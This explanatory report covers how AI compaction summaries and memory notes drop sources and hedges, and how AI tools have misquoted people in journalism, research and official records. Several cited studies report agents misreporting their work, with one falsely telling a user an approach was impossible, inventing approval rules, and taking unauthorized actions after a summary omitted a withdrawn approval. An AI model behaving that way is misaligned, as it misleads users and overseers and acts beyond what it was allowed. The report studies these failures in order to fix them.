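Compaction summarizes a model's work in the middle of a task. When the context window is nearly full, typically at 90% to 95%, the software asks the model for a summary, removes the older history and continues from the summary (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, 2026). Consolidation prepares notes for later tasks. A program extracts short statements from a conversation, stores them and retrieves the relevant ones, perhaps weeks later.

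*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the compaction instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Under these instructions, the model writes a "handoff summary for another LLM" with the progress so far, key decisions, constraints and next steps. The next model then reads that "another language model started to solve this problem". Some systems keep the full history in a searchable file, but an agent has little reason to search for something if the summary gives no sign of it.

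In the original history, each message has a label such as "user" or "tool", but the notes are usually plain sentences. If an agent reads the invented panel's transcript and stores "The product ships in spring", the note won't later show that an engineer was guessing.

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, describe a coding agent that found a way to do exactly what its user wanted, but its context was compacted before it had built anything. It then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that its earlier approach was impossible. The researchers reran the session from the point of compaction, 35 times with each of three compaction methods. Their own method keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word, and warns the agent that these are earlier claims. With this method, the agent kept to its original approach about twice as often as with a model-written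 summary or a rival tool. Removing the warning and other guidance made no significant difference, so keeping the original wording probably mattered more. The main experiments cover only one session.

### A remark that was once true

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested what happens when a stored remark goes out of date. In each test conversation, someone mentions that a colleague, Alice, has become an administrator, then the conversation moves on. Kwon gave the conversations to mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a language model to turn conversations into stored facts. After Alice had lost her administrator rights, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used those facts to decide on her requests for access to files.

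When the conversation mentioned the change, both mem0 and LangMem recorded it, and Claude wrongly granted none of the 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, both products kept the promotion as a plain fact, and Claude wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0's notes and 12 of 16 with LangMem's.

No memory system can record a change that nobody reports to it. But the systems' notes also lost details that might have made a reader cautious. In a published example, mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026" without recording who had mentioned it. LangMem wrote "last week", which will be wrong for anyone who reads the note a month later.

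Kwon describes this as turning hedged remarks into confident facts, but the published sample remarks, such as "Alice made admin last Friday", contain no hedges. Those notes lost the attribution and the casual tone. A small test of a third product, Zep, gives better evidence about hedges. For 12 invented people, Zep never recorded "probably an admin" as fact, but it recorded "rumor has it" claims as fact in 11 cases.

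Kwon also gave five models the false claim about Alice directly, in several wordings, to see what they respond to. The table shows how often they wrongly granted access. A model that treated the claim as fact would score 81% because of the mix of requests.

| Wording | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (%) | GPT-4o mini (%) | Qwen2.5 72B (%) | Llama 3.1 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
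| Credited to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Credited to "the system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Reportedly" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 68 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Naming the source made little difference except with Haiku. Most hedges made a large difference, but "reportedly" worked like a flat statement on four of the five models. Explanations from GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt that the word expresses. Sonnet's usually did, but it still granted access. A summary that says "reportedly" may therefore be clear to a person but fail to make an agent cautious. Newer models may do better, since GPT-5.4 wrongly granted only 5% of requests when the claim was hearsay.

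### Original wording, warning tags and a second source

A store can also keep each message word for word, but this helps only if the agent takes the original wording into account. Kwon tried this with a remark about Alice's promotion that had never been true. Sonnet then referred the requests to a human instead of granting them, but the other four models still granted access as often as they did with rewritten notes.

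Adding an "unverified" tag to a confident note did not reliably prevent errors. In one access test, it cut Sonnet's wrong grants from 77% to 18% but left those of GPT-4o mini and Qwen at 77%. When the note was correct, the tag led Haiku to refer 74% of requests to a human unnecessarily. Telling the models not to trust the note made them refer every request.

Kwon's explanation is that a tag leaves the confident claim beside it intact, whereas "Alice is probably an admin" makes the claim itself tentative. That doesn't fully account for the results, because "recorded but never verified" reads much like a tag, yet it worked on every model.

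A second source worked best. When three of the models could also consult a staff directory, they made every decision correctly and referred nothing unnecessarily. However, this directory was always right, and real directories sometimes contain errors.

These scenarios are small and constructed, with 16 to 72 decisions in most tests. Kwon presents them as showing how the failure happens, not how often it happens in practice.

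### When a report becomes the user's own statement

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, studied a loss of standing they call authority collapse. This happens when a note keeps a claim but loses the source information that limited how an agent could use it.

In one of their examples, a user tells an airline's assistant, "My home city is Asterhaven." In a matching conversation, the user never says this, but a search result includes a third-party report that the user's home city is Asterhaven. Both conversations can produce the note "The user's home city is Asterhaven." An agent that later updates the user's profile should rely on the note only in the first case, because only the user can authorize the change, even though the claim may be true in both.

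The researchers wrote 350 such pairs and had seven models turn them into notes. Each model followed seven sets of instructions in turn, five of them adapted from existing memory products. An LLM judge sorted the results for the conversations in which the user had not made the claim:

- Omitted means that no note contained the claim.
- Preserved means that the note kept the claim and its limits, as in "a third-party report says".
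- Upgraded means that the note gave the claim more authority than its source had.

The last column is derived from the published rates.

| Model | Omitted (%) | Preserved (%) | Upgraded (%) | Upgraded, as a share of claims kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 87.3 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.4 | 7.2 | 16.4 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.2 | 3.6 | 20.2 | 85 |
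| GLM-5.2 | 63.2 | 16.1 | 20.7 | 56 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 65.6 | 8.9 | 25.5 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 9.0 | 30.4 | 77 |
| Average | 74.0 | 8.2 | 17.8 | 68 |

Upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions. In the other, GPT-5.5 omitted all 350 claims. Omission may be right for an assistant's memory, which doesn't have to include every rumour about a user, and the models did keep the user's own statements more often (61.5%). But omitting claims in this way from a panel summary would leave out a speaker.

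When the researchers marked the claim as something the model had to store, upgrades rose to 55.8%. When they also told the model to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement, upgrades fell to 9.9%, and the notes kept about as many claims. General advice seems less effective than these specific instructions. The instructions adapted from LangMem tell the model not to turn reported information into unqualified fact, yet the upgrade rate with them was 16.0%, close to the average.

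### Does a label help?

Zhan and colleagues next gave agents ready-made notes and a task that depended on them. When the notes omitted the source, agents took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the permitted one in 49.4%. The rates had to be similar because the note was the same in both cases. Adding the source in words, as in "a third-party report says", lowered forbidden actions only to 40.5%.

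Storing a separate authority label with the note lowered them to 5.8%, while permitted actions rose slightly, to 53.9%. The label marks a claim as authorized by the user, attested by a trusted source or unendorsed. It may work better than Kwon's "unverified" tag because it concerns what an agent is allowed to do with a claim, not how reliable the claim is. However, the two studies also used different models and tasks.

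In a test of the whole process, from conversation to action, a language model identified the message each note came from, and a fixed rule turned that message's role into a label. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, and permitted actions rose from 139 to 140. The result is strong but comes from one combination of models on artificial conversations.

For a panel, the rule would also have to change so that the label depends on who was speaking and in what capacity. It treats anything from a tool as unendorsed, so an agent that opened the panel's transcript with a tool would give the regulator's decision and the moderator's rumour the same label.

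### Instructions that nobody gave

A handoff summary covers what has happened and what the agent should do next. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, checked such summaries for permissions and requirements that contradicted the record. The agents worked on invented office and coding tasks, each with a list of what they were allowed to do.

In one set of new tests, 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% by gpt-oss-20b contained an unsupported restriction, such as an approval requirement that didn't exist. Unsupported permissions appeared in 0.1% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss-20b's. A case counted only if two AI readers agreed on it, and they read only summaries that a simple program had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. Both models are small, and larger commercial ones may behave differently.

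Many restrictions in the earlier development tests seem to have begun as guesses. In 46 of 64 cases, the agent had already connected the action with approval in its reasoning, often with phrases such as "I might need approval". In its summary, the agent then inflated the certainty of its own thoughts by stating a requirement or listing a request for approval as the next step.

Chu tested whether such sentences mattered by rerunning the agents with neutral filler in their place. For restrictions, the planned test found no significant change. The next agent asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 without the restriction. A follow-up found a significant effect (*p* = 0.027), but it disappeared when Chu left out either of two task templates.

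False permissions were rarer but seemed to matter more. Removing them cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs, though Chu chose this pooled comparison after seeing the data. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. In one case, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and then withdrew his approval, but the summary reported only the approval. The next agent renamed the folder in two of four runs with that sentence in the summary, and in none when it was replaced.

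Chu prevented most of the invented restrictions by replacing the sentence "Some actions need approval" in the agents' standing instructions with one explaining that only the rules or the user's request can require approval. The share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks, and agents asked for necessary approvals about as often as before.

### Removing entries without a source

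In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) argue that compaction instructions encourage this mixture of record and plan. Of the 29 sets of instructions they collected from agent systems, 21 call for decisions or next steps. They also checked whether each of 26,881 entries in summaries from OpenClaw, a widely used system, came from a tool's output or an earlier summary. They found no such source for 3.4% of exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, compared with 67.7% of to-do items and 86.1% of pending user requests.

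Those last two figures sound worse than they are. The user's original request didn't count as a source because the agent could still read it after compaction. A sensible plan based on that request therefore counted as unsupported. Entries with a source were also correct about as often as entries without one (92.2% and 90.6%).

Still, some of these entries caused mistakes. AI annotators judged that in 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that made the run fail carried out a specific entry in the summary. In one task, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log had a yes or no for each habit, so the agent should have changed meditation to "no". But the summary recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line.

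Min and Chen's remedy, source-judged compaction, checks each entry after the model writes the summary. A program finds related tool outputs, and a second model estimates the probability that the entry contains information from them or from the previous summary. If the probability is below 0.5, the program deletes the whole entry. In the habit-log task, this removed the mistaken decision, and the agent succeeded in all three attempts instead of only one of them.

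Across two benchmarks and two models, the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. Average success rose in three of the four settings and fell by one point in the fourth. But the method can delete useful entries. In one case, it removed a note that a message should go only to new recipients, and one of the models then failed two of three runs.

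The check concerns where information came from, not whether the entry reports it correctly. An entry that credited the researcher's figure to the moderator, or dropped "early results suggest", might well pass because its information would still come from the transcript.

### Is forgetting the bigger problem?

Other research suggests that compaction mostly loses facts rather than inventing them. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress 2,000 facts about drugs into about 3,000 characters and then asked it about them. It answered 40% of the questions correctly and said that it didn't have the information for the other 60%. Heavy losses were inevitable, since the summary had only about one and a half characters per fact.

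Their other test is closer to ordinary work. They put 20 project rules, such as using servers only in the European Union, into a long conversation and compacted it repeatedly. On average, 91% of the rules remained after one round, 62% after two and 46% after three. The model produced work that broke the lost rules and gave no warning that any were missing.

Salle and colleagues found that the first summary in a software-building test dropped about one of the task's three rules on average. In real coding sessions, summaries lost instructions about how to work or what not to do about six times as often as they lost descriptions of what to build. For the two models with the largest context windows, the timing of summarizing the conversation hardly affected test scores, probably because agents can recover most other information by rereading their files. They can't recover a rule this way if the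 user mentioned it only in conversation.

The results from Zahn and Chana don't contradict those from Chu or from Min and Chen. A model asked directly about a drug can answer "I don't know", but an agent writing its next steps has to fill the gap with something, and no one asks it whether information is missing. An omission can also create a false statement, as it did when the summary left out Ben Mehta's withdrawal.

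Models seem to omit claims more often than they upgrade them. Zhan and colleagues' models omitted about four times as many claims as they upgraded, and Chu found unsupported policy in only a few percent of summaries. But the studies count different things, so we can't calculate an exact ratio from their rates.

### Reviewing an agent's work from its summary

A compaction summary is good evidence of what the agent will rely on next, but weaker evidence of what happened. A reviewer who wants to know whether someone approved an action should find the original message and check whether that person later withdrew the approval, because a claim that the summary states confidently may have started as a guess.

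Claims that a task is complete need similar care. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes an agent that operates a computer, includes instructions for summaries to distinguish between actions the agent issued, effects it observed and unresolved claims of completion. If a summary reads "exported the report", the reviewer should check whether the agent saw the saved file or only gave the command.

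Missing rules are harder to notice, since a summary without them can still read well. The reviewer needs a separate list of the original instructions, especially the prohibitions, to compare with the summary. Each round of compaction can look harmless, as with repeated paraphrasing, but the previous summary may already contain the error. After several rounds, the reviewer should therefore compare the latest summary with the original history.

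Few reviewers have time to trace every sentence. In Min and Chen's data, names and numbers nearly always had a source, so approvals, restrictions and next steps are probably better to check first.

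## What have these errors done in journalism and research?

AI tools have put invented quotations into published articles and credited real statements to the wrong people. News organizations have withdrawn articles, suspended one journalist and dismissed another. The best-documented cases below come from journalism, partly because people who are misquoted in an article can read it and object.

### A test by 22 broadcasters

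The broadest evidence comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each assistant to use their own broadcaster's material where possible. They checked 2,709 answers for problems and rated each problem significant or minor. Some broadcasters also added their own questions, which brought the total to about 3,000 answers.

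| What the journalists checked | Answers with a significant issue (%) | Range across broadcasters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the points below | 45 | 26–67 |
| Sourcing | 31 | 14–51 |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20 | 8–40 |
| Enough context | 14 | 4–24 |
| Direct quotations (only answers that had any) | 12 | 2–25 |
| Opinion kept apart from fact | 6 | 1–17 |
| Slant that readers might blame on the broadcaster (only answers that referred to its material) | 6 | 2–15 |

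The 45% is the share of answers with a significant issue of any kind, so it is not a misattribution rate. The largest category, sourcing, includes answers with no links and answers whose links led to pages that didn't contain the claim. Gemini had a significant sourcing issue in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other assistants. The published rates imply that, without Gemini, about 34% of answers had a significant issue of any kind and about 18% had a significant sourcing issue.

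The figure for direct quotations comes closer, because the journalists checked both the words and the speaker. Of the 1,053 answers it covers, 12%, or roughly 126, had a badly wrong quotation. That total combines invented quotations, altered ones and accurate ones attributed to the wrong speaker. Gemini had the highest rate, at 20%. Copilot quoted least often and had the lowest, at 4%.

Some of the variation between broadcasters may come from stricter or more lenient raters, and each broadcaster judged only about 120 answers. Broadcasters also have an interest in the result. In its press release, the EBU (2025) says it and its members are pressing regulators to enforce the laws on information integrity. That is a reason to look at the individual examples, where readers can compare the answer with the source, though it doesn't make the ratings wrong.

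The study tested answers to questions about the news, not summaries of meetings. The assistants first had to find suitable articles, and many errors came from old ones. Several assistants named Pope Francis as the current pope weeks after his death. A program that receives a transcript can't make that mistake, so 45% would probably be too high for meeting summaries. But attribution may be harder in meetings, because a transcript may call someone "speaker 3", while a news article usually names its speakers clearly.

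### Wrong speakers and altered words

In one answer, ChatGPT quoted Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, as calling his country's minerals deal "balanced and fair". The words came from Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister, and the article ChatGPT cited attributed them to her. The mistake made the remark seem more authoritative, since a president's endorsement of a deal carries more weight than a minister's.

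Assistants often credited an opinion to the broadcaster that had reported it. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with a claim about climate change and forest fires that came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's Viktor Orbán. When Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it wrote that, according to the site, he had not.

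In December 2024, one of Apple's AI-written notifications made it appear that BBC News had published a false story saying that the man arrested over the killing of a US insurance executive had shot himself (Owen, 2025). Apple suspended the notifications the following month.

The EBU examples also show the other losses described in earlier sections. Copilot stated as fact a Czech politician's view, given in an interview, that NATO membership gives the best security guarantees in modern history. It also drew on an article about a radio debate between two opposing views but reported only one of them. After an earthquake in Myanmar, the US Geological Survey's model gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini kept a hedge but left out the probability, writing that the agency had estimated the toll "could exceed 10,000".

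Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham included a section headed "Key Quotes". Sharon Graham, the head of the Unite union, had said that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts", but Perplexity quoted her as saying that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". This would be an acceptable paraphrase, though milder than the original, but it is false as a quotation. The section's other quotation, attributed to a city council spokesperson, appears to be invented, as does one attributed to the union elsewhere in the answer.

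### Have the assistants improved?

The BBC had published a smaller test in February 2025. In it, 13% of the quotations that assistants took from BBC articles were altered or missing from the article, according to Owen. That figure isn't directly comparable with the later 12%, because the BBC counted quotations from its own articles and the EBU counted answers from 22 broadcasters.

A fairer comparison uses only the BBC's ratings from both rounds. Between the first round (362 answers) and the second (237 answers), the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. The BBC changed some of its methods between rounds. The first round also used paid versions of some assistants, while the second used free ones, which if anything should have made the improvement look smaller.

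The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but in July 2026 it was still citing the same figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Those figures are for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now several generations old, so they are a poor guide to how often the best current models misquote people.

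Reuters Institute surveys put the share of people who use AI chatbots for news at 7% in 2025 and 10% in 2026. BBC research found that just over a third of UK adults completely trust AI to summarize information accurately. Errors in a summary can also harm the news organization it misrepresents, since 42% said in the same research that they would trust the original source less if an AI summary of it contained errors.

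### Politico's live summaries

Politico, a US political news outlet, published AI-written summaries of live events in 2024, including the Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. Of the newsroom cases here, this is the closest to a panel summary.

Politico's union objected that one AI summary misattributed political actions and used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide forbids (NewsGuild, *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations*, 2025). The union's release doesn't name the politicians or explain who spotted the error, but it says Politico removed the mistakes quietly, without following its usual procedure for corrections.

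The dispute also covered Report Builder, a tool that wrote policy reports for subscribers. Its mistakes included a claim that *Roe v. Wade*, the overturned Supreme Court ruling on abortion, was still law. According to Roush (2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*), Politico's managers argued at the hearing that experimental tools like these did not have to meet its normal editorial standards.

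The arbitrator found in November 2025 that Politico had broken its union contract by launching both products without the required notice, negotiation or human oversight. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he also found that the live summaries ran prominently on the homepage without human editing, and that Politico left factual errors uncorrected. He accepted that AI was faster, but wrote that the tools, as Politico had used them, could not match human accuracy.

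Ponsford (2025) reports in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* that Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief said they respected the decision. The company later agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to bring back the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

Most of the detail about the errors comes from the union, which had a case to win, though the arbitrator's findings support the main points. The ruling establishes that nobody at Politico edited the summaries before readers saw them. But it is about a labour contract, gives no error rate, and can't show whether a reporter typing updates at the same speed would have made fewer mistakes.

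### The Washington Post's AI podcasts

In December 2025, *The Washington Post* launched a feature that turned its articles into personalized podcasts with AI hosts. Within 48 hours, staff had noticed misattributed and invented quotations. Some episodes also presented a source's words as the newspaper's own position, the same fault that ZDF and SVT complained about. *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) is based on four people familiar with the matter. The newspaper's head of standards called the errors "frustrating for all of us" in a message to colleagues.

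The company had reason to expect trouble. In *‘Iterate through’*, Tani (2025) describes an internal review in which the newsroom's testers judged between 68% and 84% of test scripts unfit to publish in each of three rounds. The reviewers thought small changes to the prompt would probably not help much, but they still recommended a launch, with a label warning of possible errors.

Those failure rates may include scripts with no wrong speaker, because the company had told testers to fail any script they were unsure about, and a script could fail for reasons unrelated to quotations. The published results don't show how many scripts contained a wrong speaker. After the complaints, a spokesperson defended the launch as a normal stage of product development and said the podcasts were clearly labelled as a test version. One editor thought the company should withdraw the tool immediately.

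A label of that kind doesn't help much with misattribution. Listeners learn from it that something may be wrong, but they can't tell whether a senator's name before a quotation is one of the mistakes. The podcast was supposed to save them from reading the article, but they would have to look it up to check.

### Summaries that became quotations

Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, wrote articles about journalism for NRC's publisher, Mediahuis. An NRC journalist could not verify some of the quotations in them. Desmarais (2026) reports in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* that NRC investigated and alleged that 15 of 53 articles contained "dozens" of false quotations.

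Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch in March 2026 and removed eight of his articles from the *Irish Independent*'s website, as The Irish Times' *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist after admission of using AI material* (2026) reports. He admitted the mistake in his newsletter. He said he had relied on AI summaries, "trusting they were accurate", according to The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI* (2026).

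His explanation points to a problem that even a good summary would have, because a summary is supposed to put things in new words. Suppose a summary of the invented panel reads, "The engineer expects a spring launch." That is a rough but tolerable account of "I'd guess we might ship in spring." If a journalist then writes that the engineer said, "I expect a spring launch," the journalist has created a false quotation by putting a paraphrase in quotation marks, though the model may have invented nothing.

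A month earlier, on 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected an AI agent's code. The agent had then apparently published a hostile article about him. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words that Ars Technica attributed to him. The site took its article down two days later, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) called the episode "a serious failure of our standards" and said that a review of recent work had found no other cases. Futurism confirmed that the site later dismissed the reporter, Benj Edwards.

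Edwards said he had been ill with a fever and had used an experimental AI tool to extract "relevant verbatim source material", according to an extract in Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. But a language model asked for exact words may not reproduce them exactly.

If the journalists had the source, they could have found the false quotations in both cases by searching it for each one. That search would have missed the Svyrydenko error because her words were in the article, so someone also has to check the name attached to each quotation.

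A suspicious colleague uncovered one of these cases, and Shambaugh, the man misquoted, uncovered the other. He had good reason to read the article because it was about him. Someone who asks one question from the floor at a conference may never learn that an article attributes to them an opinion they don't hold.

### Interviews and focus groups

Researchers who study people's experiences often interview them individually or in focus groups, then read the transcripts for recurring themes. A language model can help by sorting remarks into themes, summarizing each theme and picking quotations to illustrate it. The quotations are the data in this kind of research, so attributing one to the wrong person can change the result.

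Suppose four nurses and four patients discuss a clinic's new booking app. Two nurses complain that it wastes time, and no patient does. If the model attributes one of these complaints to a patient, the researcher will report that both groups complained, and the clinic might then redesign screens that patients had no trouble with. Checking only that the quotation appears in the transcript would not catch the error, because the wording is correct.

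An invented quotation adds a view that nobody expressed. The risk is probably greatest when a researcher asks for one quotation per theme, because the request calls for a quotation even if no participant said anything quotable. Perplexity's "Key Quotes" section had a similar form, and neither of its quotations was accurate.

The EBU's 12% isn't a sensible estimate for this work, because a researcher can give the model a fixed set of transcripts instead of having it search the web. Khairy and colleagues found that models rarely named the wrong speaker when answering questions about meetings, but the transcripts they used had correct speaker labels. Correct labels are harder to get for a focus group, where people interrupt each other, give short replies and often share a single microphone.

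Even a low error rate can matter when the groups are small. In the clinic example, one wrong label in perhaps 200 remarks, an error rate of 0.5%, is enough to turn "only nurses complained" into "nurses and patients complained". The same mistake would barely affect a theme that 60 of 80 people raised.

A model that condenses 30 interviews into five themes may also drop a view that only one person held, and in qualitative research unusual cases are sometimes the interesting ones. The earlier results on minority views in survey answers suggest this is a realistic worry.

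Misquoted participants are also unlikely to complain. Researchers usually hide their names, so a nurse would have to recognize herself as "Participant 4" in a journal she may never read. Outside readers often can't check the quotations because the transcripts are confidential. Only the research team, which has the recordings, is likely to catch the error. Checking every quotation in its original context takes time, but a paper typically prints only a small part of what participants said.

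### A panel remark that becomes a finding

AI research assistants search for sources and write answers with citations. Suppose someone asks one how reliable the safety test from the invented panel is. It finds the transcript and answers, "The test misses about a third of failures," with a link. The link works and the transcript contains the figure, but the researcher gave it in conversation as an early result. A reader who sees a citation may assume that it comes from a published study. Overgeneralized summaries of papers cause a related problem, although in those cases a paper does exist.

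Copilot's answer about NATO made this error with an interview as its source. Other answers in the EBU study relied on even less suitable sources. ChatGPT used a Reddit thread to support a claim about voters in eastern Germany. Perplexity based part of an answer about Tesla on a satirical column without telling readers that it was satire. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, complained that assistants treat social media posts, personal blogs and established news organizations as equally reliable.

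Yle's journalists also noticed what they called "ceremonial citations", references that make an answer look well researched but don't support it. These are easier to catch than the error in the panel example, because anyone who opens the link will find the claim missing. A reader who checked the panel remark would find "a third of failures" and might well stop there. They would need to read the whole sentence and check who said it to see that the figure was preliminary.

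Once a paper has repeated the remark, later writers can cite the paper and never see the transcript. Columbia Journalism Review describes false quotations and citations by journalists and academics as a growing menace, and says that people often misquote its own writers and the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. This testimony comes from people who are quoted a lot and can't show how common the problem is, but it suggests that the errors found in newsrooms also occur elsewhere.

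### The case for using AI anyway

These errors don't show that journalists and researchers should avoid AI. Even the union that fought Politico wants to keep some uses. Ponsford notes its view that AI can help reporters go through hundreds of thousands of emails for an investigation, provided that journalists have the final say over what they publish. A staff member at *The Washington Post* told Semafor, the news site that broke the podcast story, that language models were helpful for transcription and research. In these uses, a reporter sees the AI's output before the public does and has a chance to correct it.

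Human editing doesn't have to remove all the benefit. According to Tani, Business Insider had published fewer than a dozen AI-written stories edited by humans by December 2025, and one needed a minor correction. That is far too few stories to establish an error rate, but it is a more encouraging start than the *Post*'s.

How much a summary helps also depends on what people would otherwise have. Plenty of reporters covered the Democratic convention, so Politico's readers lost little if they ignored the AI version, but a small-town planning meeting may have no reporter at all. Even an imperfect summary of that meeting could alert a reporter or resident to a decision they had missed, and they could check the recording before quoting anyone. The case for using such a summary is weaker if it goes straight to the public, because a summary that misquotes a local official may be the only account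 of the meeting that most people see.

Reporters make these errors too, and in one case ChatGPT seems to have made theirs worse. It claimed that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had called US tariffs a "stupid trade war". The Canadian broadcaster that checked the answer found that he had actually said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had already reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, putting only the word he did say in quotation marks, and the broadcaster thought ChatGPT's version probably came from those reports.

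The EBU study didn't give human writers the same test, so it can't show whether 12% is better or worse than a newsroom would manage. A fair comparison would give reporters and models the same recording and deadline, then check the wording and speaker of every quotation. It would also need a third group, reporters with a searchable AI transcript. The transcript might well reduce misquotation, because reporters could find a passage and listen to it again instead of reconstructing it from hurried notes.

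## What happens when the summary becomes the official record?

A meeting summary is often only a convenience. If it records an engineer's guess about a spring launch as a promise, a colleague can ask her what she meant. But boards, legislators, auditors and courts may read an official record years later to establish who knew about a problem, who objected and who promised to fix it. By then, the people involved may have left or forgotten what was said, and some may have a reason to remember it differently.

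Suppose the auditor from the invented panel sits on a company's board and tells the other directors that a safety test measures the wrong thing. A summary that reads "The board discussed the safety test" would remind anyone who was there of what she said. But if the product later injures someone, a court will want to know whether the directors had heard a warning, and the auditor will want proof that she gave one. The summary is accurate, but it wouldn't help either of them because it leaves out what she said.

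### The Iraq estimate and its public version

People dropped hedges and dissents from official documents long before AI. On 1 October 2002, US intelligence officials issued a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Three days later, the director of central intelligence published an unclassified white paper with almost the same key judgments. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the two texts.

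| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons programme | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active | A judgment became a fact |
| Production of chemical weapons | "We assess that Baghdad has begun" making four named agents | Baghdad "has begun" making agents, "probably including" those four | The main claim became a fact, but the list gained a hedge |
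| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", probably 100 to 500 metric tons | "Probably" a few hundred metric tons | The admission of weak evidence disappeared |
| Aluminium tubes | The Department of Energy thinks they are probably not for nuclear work | "Some believe" they are probably for conventional weapons | The dissenters lost their name |
| Drones | An Air Force footnote disagrees that they are mainly for chemical or biological attack | "Most analysts" think one is probably for biological attack | The dissent disappeared |
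| Use of biological weapons | Lists ways to deliver them | Adds "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" | The threat grew |

Dropping "we judge" is the viewpoint distortion described earlier, since it presents what the agencies thought as a fact about Iraq. The official who oversaw the drafting told the committee that he had advised against "we" "purely for stylistic reasons". He didn't know which body would sign the paper, so readers might not have known who "we" were. He also thought the heading "key judgments" showed that everything below it was an assessment. That is a reasonable defence of the document as a whole, but it doesn't apply when someone quotes a sentence without the heading.

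The style rule didn't require dropping the hedges either. A 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once but kept phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq probably". An organization that tells a language model to write impersonal minutes could repeat the 2002 mistake unless it also asks for impersonal hedges like these.

The missing names mattered because the dissenters were the leading experts. The Department of Energy had the government's nuclear specialists, and Air Force intelligence was mainly responsible for technical analysis of drones. Even in the classified estimate, the "most agencies" that thought the tubes were for nuclear work were a weaker majority than the phrase suggests. The four agencies that analysed all kinds of intelligence were split two to two, and the majority came from counting two others whose main job was to collect intelligence.

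Officials said the dissenters were not named for security reasons. If Iraq learned that a US agency thought the tubes were for rockets, they said, it could use that as a cover story. The committee still concluded that leaving out the names gave readers an incomplete picture of the debate.

The white paper appeared as Congress prepared to vote on going to war. President Bush cited the drones in a televised speech that month, and Secretary of State Colin Powell discussed them at the United Nations in February 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. The committee's vice-chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said the changes "broke all in one direction", towards a more dangerous Iraq. The one exception was the "probably" that the white paper added to its list of chemical agents. An aide told the newspaper that neither the director nor the official in charge of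 the estimate could explain who had added the words about the US homeland.

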